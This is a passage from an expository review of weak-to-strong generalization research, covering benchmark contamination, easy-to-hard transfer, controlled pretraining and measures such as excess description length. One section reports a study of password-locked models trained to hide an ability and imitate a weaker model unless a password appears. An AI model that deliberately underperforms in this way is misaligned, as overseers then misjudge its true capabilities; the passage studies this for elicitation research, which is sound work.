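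In a weak-to-strong study, the supervisor and the student should have similar training cutoffs. Otherwise the student might outperform the supervisor simply because its training data includes more recent news.

### Rewritten benchmarks

Investigators can compare a benchmark's original items directly with rewritten ones if both are equally hard. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 school maths problems, to match the difficulty of the existing GSM8K set. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps. The researchers then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too.

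Three checks tested how closely the new problems matched GSM8K. People who had not written any of the problems solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 of the new ones. When shown four GSM8K problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets.

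Some models' accuracy dropped by up to 8% on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K also tended to drop more, which suggests partial memorization. The leading models of 2024 dropped little or not at all. Zhang, Da and colleagues think the more likely reason is that these models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. An equal score on both sets therefore shows that a model didn't need to recall the old problems, but it doesn't rule out that the model had seen them in training.

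Private test items don't stay private forever. To test commercial models, the researchers had to send GSM1k to the companies that run them, and they promised to publish the set by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on it.

Turning existing problems into templates takes less work than writing new ones. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2025) does this with 100 GSM8K problems. According to *LPDS* (2026), each template keeps the solution steps and leaves the names and numbers open. With 50 versions of each problem, the set has 5,000 items. Mirzadeh and colleagues found lower accuracy on the new versions across 25 models and took this as evidence that the models don't really reason.

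Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of those models again and found a significant change in only eight. Fifty versions of one problem are not independent tests, because a model that finds one version hard will probably find the others hard too. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the remaining significant cases. So a model that has memorized nothing could still do worse on the new versions because it is bad at long multiplication.

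Templates also don't stop a model from recalling methods it already knows, as Shao and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with changed numbers suggest. A weak-to-strong gain that persists when the numbers change therefore rules out little beyond recall of stored answers.

### Easy training items and hard test items

An investigator can also vary the difficulty of the items. People who supervise a more capable system will label easy items well and hard ones badly, so it matters whether training on easy items improves performance on hard ones.

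Burns and colleagues tested this on chess puzzles with true labels, so that difficulty was the only obstacle. The puzzles came from the website Lichess, which rates puzzles and players on the same scale. Models fine-tuned on puzzles rated below cutoffs of 800 to 1300 did better than the untrained model on the test set as a whole. They often improved even on puzzles rated 1500 or higher, well above the training range. But on puzzles rated 2000 or more they did about the same as the untrained model or slightly worse, so an average gain can hide a lack of improvement on the hardest items.

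Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, got a more encouraging result with questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge. They measured accuracy on hard questions after training on easy ones, after training on hard ones, and without training, and calculated

supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

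This measure resembles PGR, but its baseline is the untrained strong model instead of the supervisor. If the untrained model scores 50% on hard questions, and training raises this to 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, easy training recovers 80% of the gap. In the main tests with Llama 2 70B, easy training recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, often with only eight or ten examples in a prompt.

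Such a small number of examples can't have taught the model college science, and Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has, at all levels of difficulty. The effect weakened when the training examples were much easier than the test questions. On college science and mathematics questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%. Hase and colleagues also warn that the models may have memorized the hard test questions, since all the datasets were public.

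Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They defined difficulty by how thousands of language models had done on each question, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Kordi and colleagues used public test results to estimate models' ability and questions' difficulty on a shared scale, where a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. They sorted each of six datasets into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest and fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models on one group at a time. Training helped most on groups close in difficulty to the training group. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and when the gap was large, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before fine-tuning.

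Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of "hard". Kordi and colleagues found that difficulty for models had little to do with school grade, question length or expert ratings. Questions that people find hard may therefore include many that are easy for models, which would make transfer look better in the earlier study by Hase and colleagues. The two studies also started from different models. Hase and colleagues obtained their main results with a model that had only been pretrained. Kordi and colleagues began with models already trained to follow instructions, so there was less left to elicit, and fine-tuning on a narrow set of questions could easily harm performance.

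A weak-to-strong study should therefore report the gain at each level of difficulty, alongside the untrained student's accuracy. If the supervisor is a small model, the natural scale is how hard the tasks are for small models. A study meant to inform human supervision needs to measure how hard they are for humans, and the two scales can lead to different conclusions.

### A supervisor on unfamiliar ground

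A new task can reduce the gain for a reason unrelated to recall. A supervisor that learned from the old items may make more frequent or more systematic mistakes when it labels the new ones. Jeon and colleagues tested this with AlexNet, an early image classifier, as the supervisor. It learned from ordinary photographs and then labelled corrupted ones for a stronger student. On 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption, the student was less accurate than AlexNet.

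Plain training recovered about 61% of the gap on ordinary photographs, but only 4% on wildlife pictures from unfamiliar camera locations. Learning which of several supervisors to trust raised the wildlife figure to 16%. A mismatch between the supervisor's training data and the task had a smaller effect when the task was to make a chatbot's replies less harmful. The student recovered 22% of the gap with a supervisor trained on judgements of helpfulness and 23% with one trained on judgements of harmlessness. But the supervisor trained on helpfulness labelled three times as many examples, which may have hidden some of the mismatch's effect.

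Researchers who replace an old benchmark with a new one should therefore also train the supervisor on the new items. Otherwise, a smaller gain could mean either that the student had been recalling the old answers or that the supervisor performs poorly on the new items.

### Invented rules

Investigators can avoid the problem of training cutoffs by inventing a rule after the model is finished. *AlgoSkill* (2026) used a synthetic benchmark of this kind to test algorithm design. Because synthetic problems might not resemble real contests, the paper also used 40 contest problems released after August 2024. Only the oldest model tested had a cutoff before that date, so the other models may have seen some of these problems in training.

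The poem task invented by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, whose hidden rule is a preference for the sun, is a better-measured example. The strong model's own labels for it were no more accurate than guessing. The same check is useful for any invented rule, because a rule the strong model can find without labels isn't new enough.

### A worked design

Suppose a shipping office puts a blue stamp on a parcel if it contains something living or is going to an island, but not if both are true. The office doesn't count seeds as living. One test item reads "a crate of goats bound for Malta", and the correct answer is no stamp.

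The student can't have stored any answers, but it knows from pretraining that goats are alive and that Malta is an island. Half of the parcels are going to islands, and half of each group contains something living, so a student that notices only one of the two conditions will score 50%.

The supervisor is a short program, so the investigator knows exactly which mistakes it makes. It treats plants as not living, so it mislabels every parcel of plants. It also mislabels a random 10% of parcels that contain animals or ordinary objects, but it follows the convention about seeds. The ceiling model trains on true labels, but the investigator leaves seeds out of its training data, so it continues to treat seeds as living. This gives the supervisor some complementary knowledge. If the training data included seeds, the ceiling model would probably learn the convention too.

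| Contents of the parcel | Share of test items | Supervisor's accuracy | Ceiling model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and ordinary objects | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Plants | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Seeds | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| All parcels | 100% | 73% | 90% |

The student trains on the supervisor's labels for all kinds of parcel. The next table gives its accuracy in idealized cases.

| What the student relies on | Animals and objects | Plants | Seeds | All parcels | Gain | PGR |
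|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall alone | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | −23 points | −1.35 |
| Elicitation of its own concept of living things | 100% | 100% | 0% | 90% | +17 | 1.00 |
| Error correction, which also picks up the seed convention | 100% | 0% | 100% | 80% | +7 | 0.41 |
| Complementary knowledge alone | 50% | 50% | 100% | 55% | −18 | −1.06 |
| Elicitation and complementary knowledge | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | +27 | 1.59 |

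A student that depends on recall has to guess, since it has nothing to recall. Error correction removes the random mistakes but keeps the mistake about plants, because that mistake is as regular as the rule itself. Elicitation removes both, because the student learns from the labels that the stamp depends on living things and islands, then applies its own idea of what is alive. It still has to learn from the labels how the two conditions combine, so this is not pure elicitation.

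Total accuracy would be poor evidence here, because a student that got half of the plants right and all of the seeds wrong would score 80%, the same as one that had only corrected random errors. The investigator has to measure accuracy on each group separately. Of 2,000 test parcels, 400 contain plants, which is enough to measure accuracy on them with a standard error of at most 2.5 points.

The length of training also affects the result. Under elicitation, accuracy on plants should rise early, as the student learns which task to perform, and may then fall as it learns the supervisor's mistake. Accuracy should fall from the start if only error correction is at work. A single measurement at the end could miss an ability that training first brought out and then overwrote.

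High accuracy on plants might also mean that the student was unable to copy the supervisor's mistake, like the earlier student that couldn't tell one vowel from another. To check, the investigator trains another copy of the strong model on the supervisor's version of the rule, without the random errors. If that copy learns to treat plants as not living, inability doesn't explain the student's accuracy. The same task can also test generalization from easy examples to hard ones, by training on goats and Malta and testing on sea sponges and Funafuti.

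A final control replaces the parcels' contents with made-up words, such as "a crate of wugs", and randomly assigns each word to animals, objects, plants or seeds. The student has no reason from pretraining to group the "plant" words with the "animal" words, so it should follow the supervisor and get the plant parcels wrong. If accuracy on plants is 70% with real words and 5% with made-up ones, most of the 70% came from what the student already knew about plants.

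The made-up version gives the cleanest evidence of learning from the labels, but it can't show elicitation, because it removes the knowledge the labels might have elicited. The same is true of any rule wholly foreign to the student. If the gain disappears on such a task, the student may just have had no relevant latent capability there, and weak labels might still bring one out on other tasks. To study latent capabilities, an investigator has to leave the student some familiar concepts, as in the parcel example, or keep a familiar task and restrict the model's training instead.

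## Controlling what the strong model knows

The parcel task gives the student a new rule without changing its pretraining. An investigator can instead keep a familiar task and choose a student whose pretraining is known or deliberately restricted. The task can then draw on real knowledge, and the investigator still knows which demonstrations of the task the student has never seen. Few people can afford to pretrain a model for this purpose, so most of the evidence comes from models built for other reasons.

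### An image model that had never seen a label

Burns and colleagues ran one small experiment of this kind with photographs. Their weak supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that Jeon and colleagues also used. Their students used two versions of DINO, a model that learns from images without captions or category names. The researchers froze DINO's weights and trained only a linear probe on top, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and tested on another 10,000.

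| Version of DINO | AlexNet | Student | Ceiling | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | +4.1 points | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | +7.6 points | 41.5% |

The larger gain has the lower PGR because the ViT version also has a much higher ceiling.

Burns and colleagues regard this experiment as free of pretraining leakage because DINO's pretraining used no labels for ImageNet or any other classification task. This rules out stored answers, since a model trained without category names can't have memorized that a picture shows a goldfish.

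DINO learned from ImageNet's own training pictures with the labels removed. ImageNet's creators had collected those pictures by searching the web for each category's name, then paying people to discard the ones that didn't show it. DINO therefore saw more than a million photographs that people had picked to fit the same 1,000 categories as the test, including over a hundred breeds of dog. A random sample of photographs would contain very few examples of most of those breeds. Selecting images this way gives the model much less help than labelled examples would, but human judgement about the task still shaped what it saw. Repeating the experiment with a model pretrained on unsorted photographs would show how much the selection mattered.

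Because DINO's pretraining used no labels, the gain looks like error correction that depends on pretrained features. The 40,000 training pictures include about 40 per category, of which AlexNet labels about 23 correctly on average. If the other 17 labels are scattered over several categories, a probe that gives similar pictures the same label will settle on the right one. DINO's features group the pictures, and AlexNet's labels name the groups. Burns and colleagues describe the student's knowledge of the task as latent, which is also fair, because the groups existed before AlexNet labelled any pictures.

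The comparison with the ceiling is harder to interpret because AlexNet was trained on ImageNet's labelled training set, which is about 30 times as large as the set of true labels used for the ceiling probes. AlexNet's labels could therefore pass on some complementary knowledge. Using more true labels would probably raise the ceilings and lower both PGR figures.

### Students taken from different points in pretraining

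The developers of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, have published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. Yao and colleagues used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, with models of about one billion parameters from the same families as supervisors. The models judged which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or, in a second dataset, less harmful. Each dataset supplied 4,000 examples to train the supervisor, 4,000 for it to label and 4,000 for testing.

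The earliest students did worse than their supervisors. Later students' accuracy rose past their supervisors' and levelled off, with some fluctuation between checkpoints. The pattern was similar for both families and both datasets.

The early failures cover a short stretch of training. Yao and colleagues give the first 15 Pythia checkpoints as an example. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints very often at the start, so the fifteenth comes at step 4,000 of 143,000, less than 3% of the way through. If the supervisor was the finished Pythia-1B, its training had used about five times as much computation as that student's. At this point the student was "strong" only in its number of parameters, and it is not surprising that a large model that has barely begun to learn English does worse than a small one that has finished training.

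Yao and colleagues also studied what changes inside the student as the gain appears. They trained a linear probe on true labels at each checkpoint. Over the first 50 checkpoints, they compared the student's accuracy with the probe's accuracy and with evaluation loss, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the student's accuracy that each measure accounts for.

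| Student and task | R² for probe accuracy | R² for evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The probe was the better predictor in three of the four settings, most clearly with Pythia. Some correlation is to be expected, since almost any two things that improve early in pretraining will correlate. The student may also have been little more than a probe itself. The paper's main text describes a linear head on a frozen model, while the appendix describes fine-tuning. If the model was frozen, student and probe differed mainly in whether their labels were weak or true, and their accuracies would be expected to rise together.

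The study can't distinguish recall from latent capability because a later checkpoint was trained on more text of every kind, including text that resembles the test items, examples of people judging answers, and general English from which it might develop the ability on its own.

Pythia can't have memorized the test items, because its pretraining text was assembled in 2020 and both preference datasets appeared in 2022. Memorization can't be ruled out for OLMo, whose pretraining text includes later web pages. But Pythia's pretraining text included plenty of online discussions in which people say which answer helped them, so the weak labels could still have elicited an ability that human text had demonstrated many times.

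### Why a head start helps

Yao and colleagues also prove a theorem about what pretraining does for the student. In their model, the true answer to an input depends only on how far the input lies along one direction in d-dimensional space. The supervisor uses a somewhat inaccurate direction, and the student has to find the right one from the supervisor's labels.

A student that starts in a random direction will be almost perpendicular to the true direction, because nearly all directions in a high-dimensional space are. For the hard concepts that the theorem covers, the training signal at that starting point is too weak to guide the student. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show that such a student makes essentially no progress, even with true labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d.

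They represent pretraining by principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. If this lies close enough to the true direction, the student starts inside a cone around the truth where the labels pull it inward more strongly than the supervisor's bias pulls it away. After T training steps,

expected squared distance from the truth ≤ aᵀ × D₀ + (1 − aᵀ) × D∞

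plus a term that vanishes as d grows. Here a is slightly below 1, D₀ is the squared distance at the edge of the cone, and D∞ is a floor that rises with the supervisor's bias and the size of the training steps. As T increases, the bound moves from D₀ towards D∞. The student improves, then gets stuck at a level that depends on its supervisor.

The bound limits the student's error without comparing it to the supervisor's. The guarantee that the student beats the supervisor therefore holds only when the supervisor lies outside the cone. The cone's guaranteed radius was also small, between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees for three typical choices of the function that turns distance into an answer. In simulations the student could start much further away, at around 50 degrees.

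In one simulation with 200 dimensions, the supervisor was 60 degrees from the truth. A student that started 84 degrees from the truth never beat the supervisor. Students that started within about 46 degrees did, but they were already closer to the truth than the supervisor before training. A separate simulation is more informative because a student that started slightly further from the truth than its supervisor still beat it, provided the training steps were the right size.

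Pretraining in this theorem uses no answers, so the student's advantage from it is a latent capability by construction. Principal component analysis can't distinguish a direction from its opposite, so the weak labels must first determine which one to use. The theorem shows that undemonstrated structure in the data could be enough for a weak-to-strong gain. It doesn't show whether language models rely on such structure, since their pretraining text contains many answers.

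### Chess models that outplay the people they imitate

The theorem's negative result about random starts applies only to its hard concepts. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models from scratch on games between weak players, and some of the models played better than anyone in their training data. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only the moves and result of each game, without the rules of chess.

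Each model trained only on games by players up to a certain rating. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model with a limit of 1500 did not surpass the players it trained on.

The gain depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it predicts for a player in the data. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and the other 60% split evenly among four blunders. A perfect imitator would play the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1 and almost always near 0. A low temperature works like a vote among the players, so it can't remove a mistake that most of them share.

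Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that, when every expert is equally likely to have labelled each input, perfect imitation at temperature 1 can't beat the best expert. Consistent with this, their chess models surpassed the players they imitated only at low temperatures. For the model limited to players rated 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The improvement appears to come more from avoiding occasional blunders than from playing slightly better throughout.

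They attribute the 1500 model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the moves varied less than in the data for the two weaker groups. Random mistakes may roughly account for the gap between 1000-rated and 1500-rated players, but apparently not for the gap between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players.

This is error correction without any pretraining to draw on. The training games may include a little expert play, since weak players memorize openings that masters worked out, but the researchers attribute the gain to the removal of errors and say it is not evidence of new abstract reasoning. Most weak-to-strong experiments instead have a single supervisor whose mistakes are consistent, so there is less disagreement for a vote to resolve. They do get the benefit of low temperature automatically, because accuracy on a yes-or-no task counts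 only the answer to which the student gives the higher probability, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.

### Facts that no single teacher knew

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work from chess to invented facts. They took the structure of a real database of facts, replaced its people and places with fictional ones, and had simulated experts write short paragraphs about them. The students were pretrained models, GPT-2 in most experiments, but their pretraining data can't have included these facts.

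In the simplest case, every expert wrote about everything and made independent mistakes. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the student answered more than 80% of the queries correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

To deal with shared mistakes, a second set of experiments gave each expert a specialty. The student could then become almost perfect even if each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. This works only if experts who write more about a subject also tend to be right about it.

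The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know that an invented composer was born in a certain town, and another might know which river runs through that town. The student, this time Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, had to name the river in the composer's birthplace. Its training included 80,000 such two-step facts, each within a single expert's knowledge. It scored 34% on questions that combined facts from different experts, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as naming the most common river. Rephrasing the single facts in varied ways raised the student's score to 37%. When the student could write out the intermediate step, it scored over 60%.

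When a student combines two experts' facts into a correct answer that none of its teachers could give, it can't be recalling that answer. Pretraining may still have taught it to chain facts together. Abreu and colleagues would have to repeat the test with a model trained from scratch to find out. They also note that their framework leaves out skill discovery, in which a student acquires an ability that none of its sources had even in part.

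### Removing a subject from pretraining

Pretraining two copies of a model, one on data that includes a subject and one on data that omits it, would show more directly where a gain comes from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such copies to make openly released models harder to misuse. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, using unfiltered text for one and, for the others, text from which they had removed documents touching on biological threats.

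The strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, or 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. A weaker version, used only in the last stage of training, sent those documents to a classifier that decided whether to remove them. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the removed topics, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning that knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

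Filtered models are useful as weak-to-strong students because they resist relearning the removed subject. A supervisor's labels on a few thousand questions contain far less information than 300 million tokens of text, so they are unlikely to teach the student that subject by accident. An investigator could train the filtered and unfiltered models on the same weak labels for questions about the removed subject, preferably a harmless one. If the unfiltered student beat its supervisor by 12 points and the filtered one by 2, most of the gain would have depended on what pretraining taught about that subject.

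That comparison alone would not separate recall from latent capability, because removing a whole subject removes the answers, the demonstrations and the background knowledge together. A series of narrower filters could pull them apart:

| What the filter removes | What a fall in the gain would suggest |
|---|---|
| The test items and any passage that states their answers | The student was recalling answers |
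| In addition, all worked examples of the same kind of task | The student relied on an ability that people had demonstrated |
| In addition, all background material on the subject | The student relied on a latent capability formed from that material |
| Nothing further, but some gain remains | General skill and the weak labels are enough |

If the gain survived the second filter and disappeared with the third, that would be good evidence of a latent capability. Each row except the last needs its own pretraining run, and each filter has to work. The first filter is especially difficult because searches of training data miss many restatements. Removing a lot of text can also make a model worse in general, so researchers should also compare every version on unrelated tasks.

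O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when the prompt included it. Researchers can therefore check a filter by testing the student with and without the relevant passage. A student that answers the questions only when given the passage lacks the knowledge but still has the skill to use it. If it fails even with the passage, the filter has damaged more than intended.

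### Models that stop at a chosen date

Developers have also filtered training data by date, producing many models with a fixed cutoff. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on historical Polish models, lists several families of such models. TiMaGPT consists of twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. Their developers wanted to test forecasts using models that had not read text from the period being forecast.

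Yearly versions of a model allow a simple test for recall. SciQ appeared in 2017, so researchers could compare weak-to-strong gains on it for students with cutoffs in 2015, 2016, 2018 and 2019. A jump between 2016 and 2018, with little change before or after, would suggest that the later students had seen the published questions. The test would not show whether students had seen the textbooks behind SciQ, many of which were online before the questions were.

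Older cutoffs allow a more ambitious experiment. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. It can't have read that genes are made of DNA, which was not yet known. Suppose a small modern model labels thousands of questions about twentieth-century biology, with many mistakes, and TypewriterLM trains on those labels. Everything it then knew about the period after 1913 would have come from the questions and labels, or from its own inferences from older science. If it beat its supervisor, it would be giving correct answers it had never seen in human text, which is close to the situation Burns and colleagues worried about.

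The models may be too weak for this. TypewriterLM scored 43.3% on the easier part of ARC, a school science test, and 27.9% on the harder part, where guessing gives about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 77.4% and 51.6%. Some of that difference reflects unfamiliar words and topics, but a student this limited might have little latent capability for weak labels to bring out, which would make a failure hard to interpret.

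Later text can also leak past a training cutoff. Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1930, correctly named the person who was US president in 1936. This could be a good guess, since Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, but Luo and colleagues treat it as leakage. Another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, wrote "Digitized by Google". Scanned books carry library stamps and modern notes, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their own filters can't remove every trace. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, adds that checking for the markers a cleaning rule targets shows only that someone applied the rule.

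Luo and colleagues tested for leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They measured each model's surprisal, or how improbable the model rated a description of the event and its year. Surprisal rose in the historical models for events after their cutoffs, but stayed comparatively even throughout in Llama 3.1 8B. This supports the claim that the cutoffs hold on average, but an investigator would still have to search the training text for the particular facts in the test.

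Fine-tuning can also introduce modern knowledge, because developers usually teach a model to follow instructions using examples written by people or newer models. Luo and colleagues instead took the responses from old documents and rejected any that used words missing from the source, apart from common function words. A weak-to-strong study should start from a model prepared this way, or from one that has only been pretrained. Fine-tuning a modern model to write like someone in 1840 is not enough, because it doesn't remove the model's knowledge of later events.

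### Abilities hidden on purpose

All these restrictions take knowledge away. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) instead gave models a known ability and hid it. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to elicit the ability without the password. The score with the password is a known ceiling, so any shortfall is a failure of elicitation.

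This is the only design here that its makers have already used in a weak-to-strong experiment. The tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, became more accurate than Llama-7B but often scored far below their level with the password. Training on more of these answers did not close the gap.

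High-quality answers worked much better. For tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer contains little information. On the mistake-explaining task, even good demonstrations left a large gap, which Greenblatt and colleagues attribute to the model's difficulty in imitating them.

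The locked models had the ability before they saw any answers from Llama-7B, so their shortfall can't be due to the ceiling model learning something new from the true labels, as it might be in an ordinary weak-to-strong experiment. Weak supervision can therefore leave much of an existing ability unused, and a low PGR doesn't prove that the student lacked the ability.

The gain over Llama-7B is harder to attribute. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that some of Llama-7B's errors were too hard for the locked model to copy, which would make the gain partly error correction. Further training alone may also have weakened the lock. When they trained the locked models on answers from the same weak model that these already imitated, accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. A stronger control would be to take a second model that never had the hidden ability and train it on the same Llama-7B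 answers. If it improved as much as the locked model, the hidden ability would have contributed little.

Password locks are probably easier to undo than natural obstacles, because the researchers had trained the models specifically to be good at these tasks. They checked part of this with tiny models that applied a series of simple functions to four numbers. Models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that learned it in fine-tuning, but all of them eventually unlocked.

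The hidden abilities were also not latent in the stricter sense, because the models had learned them partly from demonstrations, such as GPT-4's solutions to coding problems. An investigator could use the toy functions to avoid this problem, by pretraining a small model on each function separately and on some of the pairs, but not the others. This model, the first student, would then train on the missing pairs, which a weak supervisor would label with 80% accuracy. A second student would get the same pretraining except for one of the functions. If the first student beat the supervisor on pairs that included that function and the second did not, the gain would have come from an ability that pretraining made possible but nobody had demonstrated.

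## Measuring how much the training supplied

Researchers can measure how much training on the labels had to add to an ordinary strong model, instead of restricting the student's pretraining. If ten labels or a few bytes of changed weights produce most of a gain, the model must already have held nearly everything the task requires. Some researchers count the bits that training supplied, while others test whether the model could already produce the right answers before that training, given enough tries.

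### Counting the bits

If a model gives a label probability p, sending that label to someone who has the same model takes −log₂ p bits. A label the model considers 50% likely takes 1 bit, and one it considers 87% likely takes about 0.2 bits.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this into a measure of what fine-tuning adds. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of an untrained model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the labels. She sends the first label, both train their copies on it, and she sends the second label using the updated model's predictions. By the end Bob has the same trained model as Alice, and the length of all her messages is the price of getting there. The final model still makes some errors, so part of that price reflects uncertainty that training never removed. Excess description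 length (EDL) subtracts this part:

EDL = Σ (bits to send label i using the model just before it trains on i) − n × (final model's average bits per label on new examples)

Here n is the number of training labels. The sum includes each label only the first time it appears in training, even if training makes several passes over the data.

Take 1,000 yes-or-no labels and a model whose loss falls from 1 bit per label to 0.2.

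| How the loss falls | Bits to send the 1,000 labels | Bits for 1,000 new labels with the final model | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the first 10 labels | At most 208 | 200 | At most 8 |
| Evenly over all 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 400 |

Both models end up performing equally well. The first needed the labels only to identify the task, while the second kept learning from them throughout training.

EDL depends on how the model is trained as well as on what it knows. With a much lower learning rate, the first model might need 100 labels to reach the same loss, and its EDL could be as high as 80 bits. Comparisons between models or tasks therefore need the same training settings.

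### Simple cases

Donoway and colleagues use several artificial cases to show how EDL behaves. If the labels are coin flips, each takes 1 bit to encode during training and 1 bit afterwards, so EDL is zero however many labels the model memorizes. This fits the random-reward experiments, where accuracy rose although the feedback held no information. The result assumes that the model starts out unsure. A model that starts out 90% confident in its own answers initially needs about 1.74 bits for each coin-flip label, so its EDL will be positive merely because it learns to be less confident.

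A few bits can have a large effect if all the model needs is to know which of its existing abilities to use. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and a single example can show which kind of reply the task calls for. Choosing among eight equally likely abilities takes 3 bits. Once the ability is identified, more examples add almost nothing, so EDL per example falls steadily as the training set grows.

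Teaching can instead make EDL per example rise before it falls. Suppose a task consists of 100 unrelated facts, each example teaches one of them, and knowing a fact saves 1 bit whenever it comes up. After a few examples, the model knows too few facts to benefit often on new questions. EDL per example is about 0.09 bits with 20 examples, 0.30 with 180 and 0.10 with 1,000. Donoway and colleagues treat such an initial rise as the sign of teaching.

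The answer format can hide that rise. If every answer has to begin with "The answer is", the model learns the phrase almost immediately, and EDL per example drops early on, as it would under elicitation. The model may then need thousands of examples to learn the subject. The researchers therefore recommend scoring only the words that carry the answer. Even a yes-or-no task has a format to learn, because a pretrained model may at first put most of its probability on other words. Comparing only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" removes this effect.

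### Measurements on language models

Donoway and colleagues report that both curves appear in practice in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, on tasks including arithmetic and reasoning. Their best evidence comes from experiments in which they first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with operators. A later task that had looked like teaching then began to look like elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which applies EDL to a wider range of tasks, found that when a model already had the ability, a few bits from a single example could often unlock a large part of its best performance.

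These experiments compare abilities a model clearly had with abilities it clearly lacked. A latent capability that nobody had demonstrated to the model might need an intermediate number of bits, and no natural point on the scale separates elicitation from teaching. A low EDL also can't distinguish elicitation from recall, since a model needs just as little prompting to start giving memorized answers.

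*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured the size of the change to the model instead. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, out of billions. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 200 bytes, which is far too little to teach a model a school subject. These percentages are not PGR, because the gap is measured from the pretrained model rather than from a weak supervisor.

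### The smallest update and the shortest program

Reinforcement learning can work with even smaller updates. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added an update built from fixed random matrices, leaving only 13 numbers (26 bytes) to train. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached 83% with 13 numbers, and generally needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

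Morris and colleagues think this is because a worked solution contains many details that don't matter, such as its wording, and supervised training makes the model learn those too. A right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit per attempt, but all of it concerns success. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed only its style, perhaps by making its answers longer.

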